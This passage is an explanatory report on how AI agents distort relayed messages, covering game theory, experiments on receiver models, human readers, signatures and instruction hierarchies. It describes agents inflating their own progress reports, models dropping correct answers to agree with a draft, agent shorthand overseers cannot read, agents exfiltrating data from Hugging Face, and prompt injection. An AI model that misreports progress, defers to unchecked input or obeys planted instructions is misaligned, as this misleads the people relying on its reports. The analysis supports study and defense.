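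Suppose the sender is an agent that knows what share $\omega$ of a job it has finished. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The user forms an estimate $a$ and wants it to equal $\omega$, while the agent wants it to be higher by a bias $b = 0.1$. Their losses are

$$(a-\omega)^2 \quad \text{for the user}, \qquad (a-\omega-b)^2 \quad \text{for the agent}.$$

Exact progress reports can't last if the agent does best when the user overestimates its progress by 0.1. If the user believed every number, an agent that was half finished would report 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the user noticed this and subtracted 0.1, the agent would then do better by reporting 0.7.

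A vague report can last. Suppose the agent only ever sends "early" or "well advanced", and switches from one to the other at a cutoff $t$. The user's best estimate is the middle of the interval, so $t/2$ for "early" and $(1+t)/2$ for "well advanced". An agent exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two messages, which means that the estimate it would like, $t + b$, lies halfway between them:

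$$t + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2} + \frac{1+t}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{t}{2}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{2} - 2b = 0.3.$$

The user estimates 0.15 when the agent reports "early" and 0.65 when it reports "well advanced". An agent at 0.3 would like the user to estimate 0.4, which is midway between the two. An agent below 0.3 prefers "early" and one above 0.3 prefers "well advanced", so neither has a reason to lie.

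Three messages won't work. By the same reasoning, each interval must be $4b$, or 0.4, longer than the previous one. If the first has length $\ell$, the three lengths add up to $3\ell + 1.2$, but they must add up to 1, so $\ell$ would be negative. With a bias of 0.1, an equilibrium of this form can therefore have at most two messages.

Both sides pay for the vagueness. The user's average squared error is

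$$\frac{0.3^3 + 0.7^3}{12} \approx 0.031,$$

compared with 0.083 with no report at all and 0 with an exact one. The agent's average loss is 0.041, whereas it would be only 0.01 if the user always knew the truth. The agent would therefore gain on average if it could somehow bind itself to report exactly.

### Chains of biased relays

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, extend the theory to messages that pass through a chain of intermediaries, each with its own interest in the final action. In equilibria where nobody acts at random, the order of the intermediaries makes no difference, and adding intermediaries can't improve on direct communication.

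The example above shows how one relay can ruin the message. Suppose an orchestrator stands between the agent and the user, and wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by $c$. When it hears "early", its own best guess is 0.15, so it would like the user to estimate $0.15 + c$. It passes on "early" only if this is at least as close to 0.15 as to 0.65:

$$0.15 + c \le 0.4, \qquad c \le 0.25.$$

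An orchestrator with a bias of 0.2 would relay both messages faithfully, although its bias is twice the agent's. Ten such orchestrators in a row would do the same, since each faces the same choice and their biases don't accumulate. But a single orchestrator with a bias of 0.8 would turn every "early" into "well advanced", and the user would learn nothing.

Their *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) shows that a second channel can solve this problem. The source sends its message to two relays at once, each with a bias of 0.8, and they report separately to the recipient. If their reports conflict, the recipient assumes the worst and acts as if the value were 0. Neither relay can then gain by changing "early" on its own. The remedy fails if both relays change it together, which two copies of the same model may be likely to do.

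When intermediaries do act at random, a chain can do better than direct communication, according to Alonso's (2022) summary of the result. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, similarly found that a small enough amount of random error in transmission can improve the outcome for almost every level of bias in the uniform case. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which applies to a given message, because noise changes how the recipient responds and therefore how much the source is willing to reveal.

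### Whether language models fit the theory

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested eight models as the sender. Each model received the true value, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The models almost always gave a number, usually the true value plus the model's bias, rather than the vague intervals the theory predicts. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

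A reader who knows about this kind of exaggeration can subtract it, so it hides very little. With a bias of 0.12, the messages removed about 82% of the uncertainty about the true value, compared with 18% in the theory's most informative equilibrium. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which too often ignored the required format. The models revealed less when their bias was larger, as the theory predicts. It made almost no difference whether the instructions told them to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty.

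When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct predicted interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. This doesn't prove that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium, since the formula is standard and was probably in their training data.

The models also had no good reason to be vague. The "receiver" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages and the true values, so it corrected for the exaggeration. With such a receiver, the sender does better by revealing everything than by sending intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do if being vague worked to their advantage.

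The theory fits coding agents best in its warning that a recipient who knows a source gains from good news should discount that news, even if every statement is sincere. Its assumption that the sender has a stable preference fits less well, because a model need not have one. In the experiment, the prompt supplied the bias. A real agent's habits come from training and may vary with the task and the wording of the request, so there may be no fixed amount by which the user should discount its reports.

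Blume and colleagues also point out that messages in this kind of model have no meaning apart from how senders use them, so it makes no sense to call one deceptive. But "done" has an ordinary meaning, and the user in the pull request case had every reason to take it literally. Some later versions of the theory allow for recipients who believe what they read or senders who lose something by lying, and inflated language can occur in these versions. They seem closer to the situation of someone reading an agent's report, although that person can often check the claim against the record, which cheap talk rules out.

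## What recipients do with a relayed message

A distorted message does little harm if the recipient notices the problem in time. If Colin has Brightwell's quote on file, he can look up the exact price. In Zeng's chains, a wrong name survived because later relays had nothing to check it against. Many recipients have something to check a message against, but it only helps if they use it.

### Agents that already had the answer

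In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an upstream agent draft an answer to a question and explain its reasoning. A second agent, the receiver, gave the final answer. It got the question, the evidence and the draft, which was everything it needed to catch a mistake. The researchers kept the question and the evidence fixed and either hid the draft, showed it, or showed a version with the opposite conclusion.

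The questions came from four benchmarks about text passages and a fifth, BIRD, in which the agent writes a database query. Five models served as receivers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the drafts in the main experiment, and 13% to 61% of them were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

Each receiver also answered every question three times without a draft. The researchers counted a question as solvable if at least two of the three answers were right, which gave 2,667 solvable cases across the five receivers. When shown the draft, the receivers got 297 of these wrong (11.1%). Kimi K2.6 did worst, missing 24 of the 75 BIRD questions it could solve alone (32%).

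The 11.1% understates the effect of a wrong draft, because many of the drafts were right. On BIRD, for example, 92 questions had wrong drafts. GPT-4o-mini answered 17 of them correctly without the draft but only 6 with it, although its prompt included a warning that the draft might be wrong and an instruction to make corrections.

The receivers usually made the same mistake as the draft. Gong and colleagues examined 82 overturned answers from two of the text benchmarks, and 77 (94%) matched the draft's wrong answer. If the drafts had merely confused the receivers, and each question had five equally tempting wrong answers, about 20% would have matched.

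One question was which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, was from the US. According to the evidence, Wang was a Hong Kong-born American and Richter was born in Connecticut. Working alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered Richter. After reading a teammate's draft that chose Wang, it wrote that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then also answered Wang "for consistency".

In another case, the evidence listed two wins by Birmingham City over Aston Villa, one in the league in 2005 and one in a cup in 2010. Asked for the most recent win, DeepSeek chose 2010 when it worked alone. When given a draft that said 2005, it quoted the passage about the league win and left out the cup win. Two annotators read 60 step-by-step answers in which DeepSeek or Kimi had followed a wrong draft and found that nearly all cited relevant evidence, so citations don't reliably show that an agent has checked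 a message.

When another model rewrote the drafts to reach the opposite conclusion, the receivers' answers shifted toward that conclusion. The table shows the scores on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and original draft | No draft | Original draft | Draft with the opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, draft wrong | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA, draft right | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
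| LBMusique, draft wrong | 11.0% | 8.0% | 50.2% |
| LBMusique, draft right | 68.2% | 90.3% | 50.9% |

The first column shows that the questions the upstream agent got wrong were also much harder for the receiver, so drafts tend to be wrong on the questions where the receiver is least able to correct them.

The rewriting changed some of the reasoning as well as the conclusion. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced only the final answer and at most one sentence of a correct draft. On these two benchmarks, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek still switched to a wrong answer on a tenth to a quarter of the questions they could solve alone. Kimi rarely switched, and on BIRD almost no answers changed. The reasoning in a draft therefore also affects the recipient's answer.

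### Why extra information can do harm

According to a standard result in decision theory, extra information can't make someone worse off on average if they are free to ignore it. Let $e$ be the evidence, $m$ the message and $u(a)$ the score for answer $a$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e,m]\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)\mid e]\Big].$$

The left side is the average score of someone who makes the best use of both the evidence and the message. They could always ignore the message and answer from the evidence alone, so their average score can't be lower than the right side.

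The principle is about averages. Even an ideal reader who trusts a usually reliable source will sometimes give up a right answer for a wrong one. The 297 overturned answers therefore don't break the principle by themselves, since drafts also corrected answers that the receivers would have got wrong. The relevant measure is the message's net value:

$$\tau = \text{accuracy with the draft} - \text{accuracy without it}.$$

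When the receivers had no evidence of their own, $\tau$ was between 11 and 76 points. When they had the evidence, it averaged −0.6 points over all 25 combinations of receiver and benchmark, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it varied widely. Outside the benchmark DROP, where drafts mostly helped, $\tau$ was significantly negative in 13 of the other 20 combinations and significantly positive in 4. Six of the 13 remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. In those settings, the receivers would have done better ignoring every draft.

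The principle fails here because the receivers weren't able to ignore the draft. Everything in a model's context window can affect the probability of each token it writes, including a draft it has been told to disregard. The data don't show whether the receivers stopped using their own evidence or used it but gave the draft too much weight.

The drafts did the most harm to receivers that were better than GPT-4o-mini at the task. Stronger upstream models made fewer errors. When GPT-5.4 wrote the drafts on LBMusique, they raised accuracy by 29.3 points even though the receiver had its own evidence. Drafts from a better source therefore turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but their mistakes can still mislead a receiver that would have answered correctly without them.

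### Four other explanations

To test whether the receivers were deferring to a teammate, Gong and colleagues kept the wrong drafts unchanged and varied how the prompt introduced them. The table shows how often receivers gave a wrong answer on HotpotQA questions they could solve alone.

| What the prompt said about the draft | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft shown | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% |
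| It came from a teammate | 26.6% | 15.6% | 4.3% |
| It came from an unverified tool | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Nothing about its source | 28.1% | 15.6% | 8.6% |
| It came from a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 25.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

None of the differences between the four labels was statistically significant. With only 64 to 70 questions per model, the study could have missed a small effect, but labeling a message unverified didn't make the agents check it properly.

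The order of reading didn't explain the result either. The receivers abandoned correct answers about as readily when they answered from the evidence before seeing the draft.

Asking a model to look again can also change its answer, whatever the message contains, so the researchers compared runs with and without a draft, using the same number of model calls. On BIRD, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers with the draft and 2 without it, while DeepSeek lost 9 with the draft and none without it.

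Finally, a draft might change the format of an answer, causing the scoring software to mark a correct answer wrong. Reading yes-or-no answers more leniently reduced the number of overturned answers but didn't eliminate them.

Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably protect recipients from the upstream agent's natural mistakes, but it worked much better against errors the researchers had planted. On HotpotQA, it cut the rate at which DeepSeek followed planted errors from 45% to 9%, and the rate for Kimi from 15% to 1%. A developer who tests a safeguard only with planted errors may therefore overestimate how well it works.

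The prompts may have made the receivers more compliant. On three of the benchmarks, the draft appeared under the heading "Initial Answer", after instructions for extracting an answer. A model could take that as a request to tidy up the draft. But this can't explain the results on BIRD, where the prompt told the receiver to correct the draft if needed.

All the questions also had definite answers, and the receivers had complete and accurate evidence. Agents in working systems often have less evidence. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents that notice a mismatch during a session and check it against their action logs. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as fact.

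### Removing the message

If a wrong message does harm, a system could withhold it. Removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 10.9 points on BIRD, 6.7 on LBMusique and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but removing a correct one lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. The system therefore needs a way to tell which drafts are probably wrong.

Suppose a detector flags some of the drafts, and a share $p$ of those really are wrong. If removing a wrong draft gains $g$ points on average and removing a right one loses $\ell$, then removing the flagged drafts pays off only if

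$$p\,g > (1-p)\,\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

For BIRD the threshold is $20.7/(10.9+20.7) \approx 66\%$. For 2WikiMultihopQA, where most drafts were right and removing the wrong ones gained little, it is $25.4/(1.7+25.4) \approx 94\%$.

Gong and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector. On BIRD, 92% of the drafts it flagged were wrong, and removing them raised overall accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, only 35% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy slightly, from 74.2% to 73.0%. Also giving those questions to a different model raised accuracy to 49.3% on BIRD and 76.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but most of the extra gain probably came from the replacement models' own ability.

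A draft with a wrong conclusion can still contain useful work. In a test with Kimi as the upstream agent, its wrong drafts lowered the receiver's accuracy by 22.8 points on the 18 questions the receiver could solve alone, but raised accuracy by 19.1 points on the other 69. When a wrong draft helped, the right answer usually appeared somewhere in its reasoning.

Receivers also did better when the draft was left in place and they were told exactly where it conflicted with the evidence. This helped more than a general warning that the message might contain errors, but someone has to find the conflicts first, and finding them reliably is much of the receiver's job.

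### Human readers

People usually read a relayed message without the original beside it. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how this affects them, using texts from their hundred-hop chains. They recruited about 200 people for each of five topics through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Some read the original text, and others read a version that had gone through 100 relays and a final rewrite for human readers. The table shows the main results. All figures except the quiz scores are average ratings from 1 to 7.

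| Text | What the researchers measured | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News about libraries | Correct answers out of 4 | 3.24 | 1.69 |
| News about libraries | Has enough information | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Hedged text on sweeteners | Author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Hedged text on sweeteners | Confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 |
| Assertive text on sweeteners | Author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
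| Three views on data privacy | Presents perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Arguments about a campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Calm post about a new job | Feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Excited post about a new job | Feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

The losses are all large by convention, which counts a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8 or more as a large effect. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. Perceived fairness fell by 0.92 on this measure for the privacy text and by 1.78 for the speaker text. Ratings of how genuine the posts felt fell by 0.97 and 0.87, respectively.

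The quiz measured what the text conveyed more than what people remembered. Readers of the relayed news did well on the cost (78% correct) and the level of public support (88%), which their version included. Only 2% gave the right number of new jobs, which was missing from their version. They could answer that the article didn't provide the number, but the quiz counted that as wrong even though it was true of their version.

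Another question asked who had called the timeline unrealistic. It offered three names and no option to say that the information was missing. Only 1% chose Robert Tran, the councilman who had said it, while random guessing would have given about 33%. The relayed version named only the mayor, so most readers presumably chose her. When a text drops the source of an opinion, readers may attribute the opinion to someone the text still names.

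Readers noticed some of the damage. They felt less well informed by the short news item and less sure that they understood the privacy debate. After reading the relayed text about the speaker, they were less confident in their own position (4.61 versus 5.31), although their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed.

The results on emotion need some caution because both relayed posts described their author in the third person, as "a user" or "the user" who was moving to Seattle. People would probably find such a report less genuine than a first-person post, even if it preserved every feeling.

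### Why polish hides a loss

Readers rated only the sweetener texts for credibility, and both scored higher after relaying. Readers had good reason to prefer the relayed version of the assertive text. The original called its claims "an irrefutable fact", while the relayed version was one modest sentence about people using sweeteners to manage their weight.

The result for the hedged text is more worrying, because readers found the relayed version more convincing than the original, by 1.04 points, and its confidence more appropriate. That version claimed that people eat back the saved calories later in the day. It also opened with "Recent research suggests", although the author had mentioned only "scattered observations". Readers couldn't tell that the relays had added the mention of research.

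A language model rewrites a message each time it relays it, so the hundredth version can be as fluent as the first, whereas a photocopy of a photocopy is visibly blurred. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that readers treat polished writing as a sign of credibility. This works reasonably well when people who write carelessly also tend to be careless with facts, but it fails when the same process loses facts and smooths the prose.

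Readers can still notice a loss that leaves a text thin, as in the list of four considerations about the campus speaker that gave no reasons. A text doesn't look thin when the change is in how certain a claim is or what it is based on. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude more broadly that relayed content loses substance and gains authority. However, they measured recall and credibility on different texts, so they haven't shown that the people who missed the facts about the libraries also trusted the article more.

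### Messages that people can't read

Someone supervising several agents may have every message they exchange and still be unable to follow them. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world that the company Emergence AI built to observe groups of agents over long periods. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, agents in a later run developed their own shorthand within days. Human reviewers couldn't follow roughly 55% of the early messages between Gemini agents and about 20% of those between DeepSeek agents, while Qwen and Mistral agents remained mostly readable.

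The phrases had stable meanings. "Clean null" meant a confirmed absence of any signal, and "cold read", which appeared 1,472 times in one world, meant a check by someone with no stake in the result. SmarterArticles therefore considers the phrases compression rather than a secret code. The evidence is still limited, because Emergence analysed its own simulation and hasn't released the full transcripts.

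OpenAI faced a similar problem after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The Indian Express reproduces one of the agents' messages to each other: "please_HOLD_swarm_I_prepare_safe_exfil_reply_zz_MAILBOX_JAN183411". OpenAI's translation begins, "Everyone, please pause while I prepare a way to copy the data out."

The translation is easy to read, but it is also a relayed message. It leaves out the word "safe", which might have meant that the agent wanted to avoid detection or damage. It also translates "exfil" (exfiltration, a security term for taking data out without permission) as plain copying. The company whose agents had carried out the attack wrote the translation, and most readers will see only that version.

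## Who said it: attribution, quotation and signed messages

People who read only OpenAI's translation of the agents' message can't tell which words the agents chose and which the translator chose. Anyone who receives a relayed message has the same problem unless the relay marks which words are its own.

Knowing who said something helps a recipient judge it. Colin can give more weight to "they were slow in March" if it comes from Karim, who handles the vendor's invoices, than if it comes from someone who heard it at lunch. He can also call Karim and ask what "slow" meant. And if the remark reaches him through both Ines and a finance department summary, he can see that it came from Karim each time and avoid counting it twice.

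Software can easily hide where a claim came from. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a setup for developers in which a root agent orchestrates subagents and writes the final answer. If the root agent writes only that "several sources" confirm a price, the user can't tell whether three subagents found different price lists or all found the same one.

### Authorship, integrity and authority

A message can come from the right person but change on the way, or arrive intact from someone who had no right to send it. Each example in the table fails in only one respect.

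| What the recipient needs to know | What would settle it | An example that fails only here |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship: who wrote this? | Proof that ties the text to a person | Dana's deputy, who may also approve documents, writes "Approved" under Dana's name |
| Integrity: has anyone changed it? | A comparison with the original | Dana writes "Approved, except for page 3", and Colin receives "Approved" |
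| Authority: was the writer entitled to say it? | A record of who may decide what | Dana approves the release of prices that only finance may release |

A digital signature can settle authorship and integrity together. Dana has a private key, which she keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone can look up. Her software computes a signature $\sigma$ from the private key and the exact message $m$, and Colin's software checks it with the public key:

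$$\sigma = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, m), \qquad \text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, m, \sigma) = \text{valid or invalid}.$$

The check fails if anyone changes a single character of $m$, so a relay that rewords a message can't keep the source's signature on it. The relay can attach the signed original or sign its own version, but its own signature shows only that the relay wrote that version.

### Three generals and one traitor

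Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out what a group can and can't do without signatures. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. Some of the generals may be traitors, possibly including the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

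Suppose the messages are unsigned, but every message arrives intact and each general knows who sent it to him. If one lieutenant tells another what the commander said, he still can't prove it.

If one of three generals is a traitor, the problem can't be solved. Cases A and B below come from Imperial College London lecture notes. Case C mirrors A and completes the argument.

| Case | Traitor | Commander to Lieutenant 1 | Commander to Lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 to Lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 1 to Lieutenant 2 |
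|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "He said retreat" | "He said attack" |
| B | Commander | Attack | Retreat | "He said retreat" | "He said attack" |
| C | Lieutenant 1 | Retreat | Retreat | "He said retreat" | "He said attack" |

Lieutenant 1 hears the same things in cases A and B, so he must act the same way in both. The commander is loyal in case A, so Lieutenant 1 must attack there, and he also attacks in case B. Lieutenant 2 can't tell case B from case C. He must retreat in case C, so he also retreats in case B. The two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things in case B, which breaks the first condition. Further rounds of messages don't help, because the traitor can keep behaving as a loyal general would in the other case.

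The general rule is that $n$ generals can cope with $m$ traitors using unsigned messages only if

$$n \ge 3m + 1.$$

Six generals, for example, are too few to cope with two traitors. If a method let them do it, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six and use the same method to cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can agree on an order even if one of them is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander told him, then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If the commander is loyal, a traitorous lieutenant can corrupt only one of the three orders each loyal lieutenant hears. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all pass on his orders honestly, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice. This takes nine messages. When Lamport and colleagues extend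 the method to seven generals and two traitors, it takes 156.

The conditions don't mention motives, so an AI relay that garbles a message by accident counts as a traitor. This makes the formula risky to apply to AI agents, because four copies of one model could misread a sentence in the same way. All four would then be traitors, and a majority vote would confirm the mistake. Voting also requires orders that a program can compare, such as "attack" and "retreat", but four models may paraphrase one instruction in four ways.

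### What signatures change

Three generals are enough if the commander signs his orders and each lieutenant shows the other what he received. In case A, Lieutenant 2 can't produce a signed order to retreat, so Lieutenant 1 attacks. In case B, both lieutenants end up with two contradictory orders signed by the commander, so they know he is the traitor and can both follow a rule they agreed on beforehand, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages solve the problem for any number of generals and traitors, provided nobody can forge a loyal general's signature and everyone can check it.

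In case A, Lieutenant 2 could also say nothing, but that would do no harm because Lieutenant 1 has his own copy of the order. Colin often has no such copy. If Ines's assistant is his only source, it can withhold a message from him without forging anything.

Suppose Dana signs "Approved" on Monday and "Wait, I've found a problem" on Tuesday. A relay that forwards only Monday's message passes every check, and Colin sends the vendor summary. Numbering her messages would reveal the missing one only if a later message reached him. A relay could also attach the bare word "Approved" to a different document, so Dana should sign a statement that identifies the exact file.

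However, a relay is sometimes right to leave something out. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports an example from OpenAI's rules for its models, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy that the user revealed in another conversation. A signature can't show whether a relay had a good reason for leaving something out.

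A signature also doesn't make a message true or a summary fair. If Ines signs a message with the wrong price, her signature proves that the mistake is hers. If her assistant signs its summary, Colin knows which assistant called the price "competitive", but not whether the price is competitive. If Dana lets an agent use her private key, a valid signature no longer shows that she read the document.

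### What the A2A protocol authenticates

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that Google introduced in 2025 to let agents from different vendors work together. In version 0.3, from July 2025, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and the login methods it accepts. The provider can sign this card. A client that connects to the agent identifies itself by ordinary web methods, such as an access token. Each message is labelled with the sender's role, "user" or "agent", and contains text, files or structured data, but the message format has no signature field.

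An agent using this version can therefore identify which agent it is talking to, just as Lieutenant 1 knows that Lieutenant 2 is speaking. But if the other agent writes "Dana approved the summary", neither the login nor the signed card shows whether Dana wrote anything. Developers can attach a signed original or add custom fields, but the recipient's software must be able to process them.

### "Dana approved it"

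When Dana tells Colin "I approve the vendor summary", her words give him permission to send it. When an agent tells him "Dana approved it", that is only evidence that she gave permission, and if the agent is wrong, Colin still isn't allowed to send the summary.

A small model shows how this evidence weakens along a chain. Let $p$ be the probability, before Colin hears anything, that Dana has approved. Suppose relays always pass on a real approval, but each one has a probability $f$ of turning something weaker, such as "Looks fine so far", into an approval. After $n$ hops, the probability that a reported approval is real is

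$$q_n = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\left[1-(1-f)^n\right]}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $f = 0.05$ (both invented), this gives about 95% after one hop, 88% after three and 71% after ten. In a long enough chain it falls back to 50%, and Colin learns nothing from the report. Asking other agents that heard it from the same relay helps him little, since they would all repeat the same mistake.

Whether he should ask Dana depends on the stakes. If a wrongly sent summary costs $L$ and asking her costs $c$, asking pays off when

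$$(1-q_n)\,L > c.$$

After three hops, if $1,000 could be lost, asking is worth up to about $125 of someone's time. If the message is easy to take back, asking might not be worth a minute. An agent that can look up Dana's decision in an approval system can usually check with almost no effort, and such lookups prevented every forbidden action in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

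*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic publishes and uses to train its model Claude, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Under it, Claude should act on behalf of its "principals" and give weight to their instructions. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the companies and individuals who build products on the model) and users. Claude should treat instructions in "conversational inputs", such as documents, search results and tool outputs, as information. It also doesn't have to follow instructions from other AI agents that aren't its principals, and may treat those agents with suspicion if they act with ill intent.

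When one copy of Claude directs others as subagents, it counts as their operator or user, while what they send back counts only as conversational input. If a subagent reports that "Dana approved the summary, and it can go out", that is a claim for the orchestrator to weigh. If the orchestrator then sends the same sentence to a second subagent, the sentence has the authority of an instruction, although the orchestrator may know only what the first subagent reported.

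A subagent told to send the summary might have little reason to object. Anthropic wants Claude to follow an operator's reasonable instructions even when the operator gives no reason, though Claude should give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. So it makes sense for the orchestrator to check a reported approval before assigning a task based on it.

Under the constitution, an operator can let users change Claude's behaviour but can't give them more trust than the operator has. If a user's message includes text attributed to the operator or Anthropic, and nothing verifies the attribution, Claude should be wary of giving that text more than a user's level of trust.

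Claude can be less wary of such text if it contains an instruction to be more cautious. Anthropic gives the example of an operator that allows swearing and a later, unverified instruction not to swear. Claude can follow that instruction, because it would stop swearing if the user asked. The same reasoning suggests that Colin's agent could act on "Dana says to wait" without checking, but not on "Dana says to go ahead". This works when waiting does little harm, but a false order to stop can do damage, for example by holding up an urgent repair.

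### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes its core as a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. OpenAI published a new version on October 29, 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users guide the model's work within both. thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* compares the new version with the previous one and finds this ranking essentially unchanged. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk.

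Some of its examples concern how far a permission extends. According to Clubic, the model must propose a $4,000 spending limit and a 24-hour deadline before booking a business trip to London. It may not exceed either limit, even if that would serve the user's interests.

A broad instruction doesn't give the model unlimited authority either. In another example, a user wants an airline's $150 change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. A lie would also have misrepresented the user, because the airline would have taken it as the user's own statement.

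Infobae reports that when the model helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, but it must state these assumptions and let the person correct them. This resembles the rule that a relay should mark its own comments.

These documents state what the companies want, but their models may not always comply. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the document. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Models may also make poor use of information about a message's source, since labelling a draft as unverified made little difference to Gong and colleagues' receivers.

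### Instructions inside the message

Suppose Ines asks her assistant to translate this line for a supplier in Madrid: "Please answer in one word: can you deliver by Friday?" The assistant should translate both the request and the question. But it might obey the request instead and write "Sí", although it knows nothing about the delivery. A program that checked only whether the output was in Spanish would accept this.

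The assistant can make this mistake because Ines's request and the text for the supplier reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Ranking instructions by source doesn't help because Ines wrote both, so the assistant has to work out who each sentence is meant for.

The source does matter when the quoted words belong to someone else. In the translation example in Anthropic's constitution, the person who asked for the translation is a principal and the other party to the conversation isn't. If the other party says, "Send me your price list", Claude should translate the sentence and let the user decide. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but not follow them directly. If the user then says, "Do what the email asks", the authority to act comes from the user.

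Someone can also plant a command in a document, hoping that a model will obey it, which is called prompt injection. In March 2026, OpenAI released IH-Challenge, a set of training data to defend against it. According to OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), the data is meant to make a model better at putting the most trusted instructions first. That should help when a planted command conflicts with what the user wants. It is less clear that it would help with Ines's line, which contains no hostile command and comes from the user herself.

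Developers can also mark where quoted text begins and ends. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Regarding the “untrusted_text blocks” Described in the Model Spec*, describes an informal trial of one such marking from the April 2025 Model Spec. The developer put the input in a block labelled as untrusted text and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to write meeting minutes from it. When the input contained explicit instructions, the model refused, replying that it couldn't follow them.

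This was one person's trial with an old model, but it shows a mistake that a test would miss if it only checked whether the model obeyed. If someone at a meeting says, "Send the slides to everyone by Monday", the person taking the minutes should write down who asked for the slides and by when, rather than send them or refuse to. A model that refuses has still treated the request as addressed to itself, and the person who was supposed to send the slides may never hear about it.

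## Designs that keep relays faithful, and what they cost

Marking where quoted text begins and ends can stop a relay from obeying the text, but it doesn't stop the relay from rounding a figure or softening a rule. The table lists separate remedies for those failures, tested by Zeng, Sun and colleagues, among others. It also includes digital signatures, whose effect follows from mathematics rather than an experiment.

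| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep every fact, name and number exact (Zeng) | Lost content | A small model lost 14.5 points of recall between hops 1 and 6, compared with 21.8 in free prose | One sentence in the prompt |
| JSON with fixed keys (Zeng) | Lost content over several hops | The same model lost 4.7 points | A larger loss at the first hop |
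| Writing each note from the full record (Liu) | Summaries of summaries | 3.47 marks instead of 1.65 | The writer has to read the whole record every time |
| Restoring all four parts of a rule (Sun and colleagues) | Weakened force | Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 0% | Someone has to know the original rule |
| Looking up permission before acting (Sun and colleagues) | Weakened force | The same fall | The damaged handoff stays in circulation |
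| Asking the model to check its work, with reasoning (Liu and colleagues) | Stance drift | GPT-5.4 preserved 77.5% of stances instead of 59.3% | More computation, and neutral messages did worse |
| Removing drafts that a detector flags (Gong and colleagues) | Wrong answers from upstream | Accuracy rose 6.0 points on one benchmark and fell 1.2 on another | A strong detector, and the loss of some good drafts |
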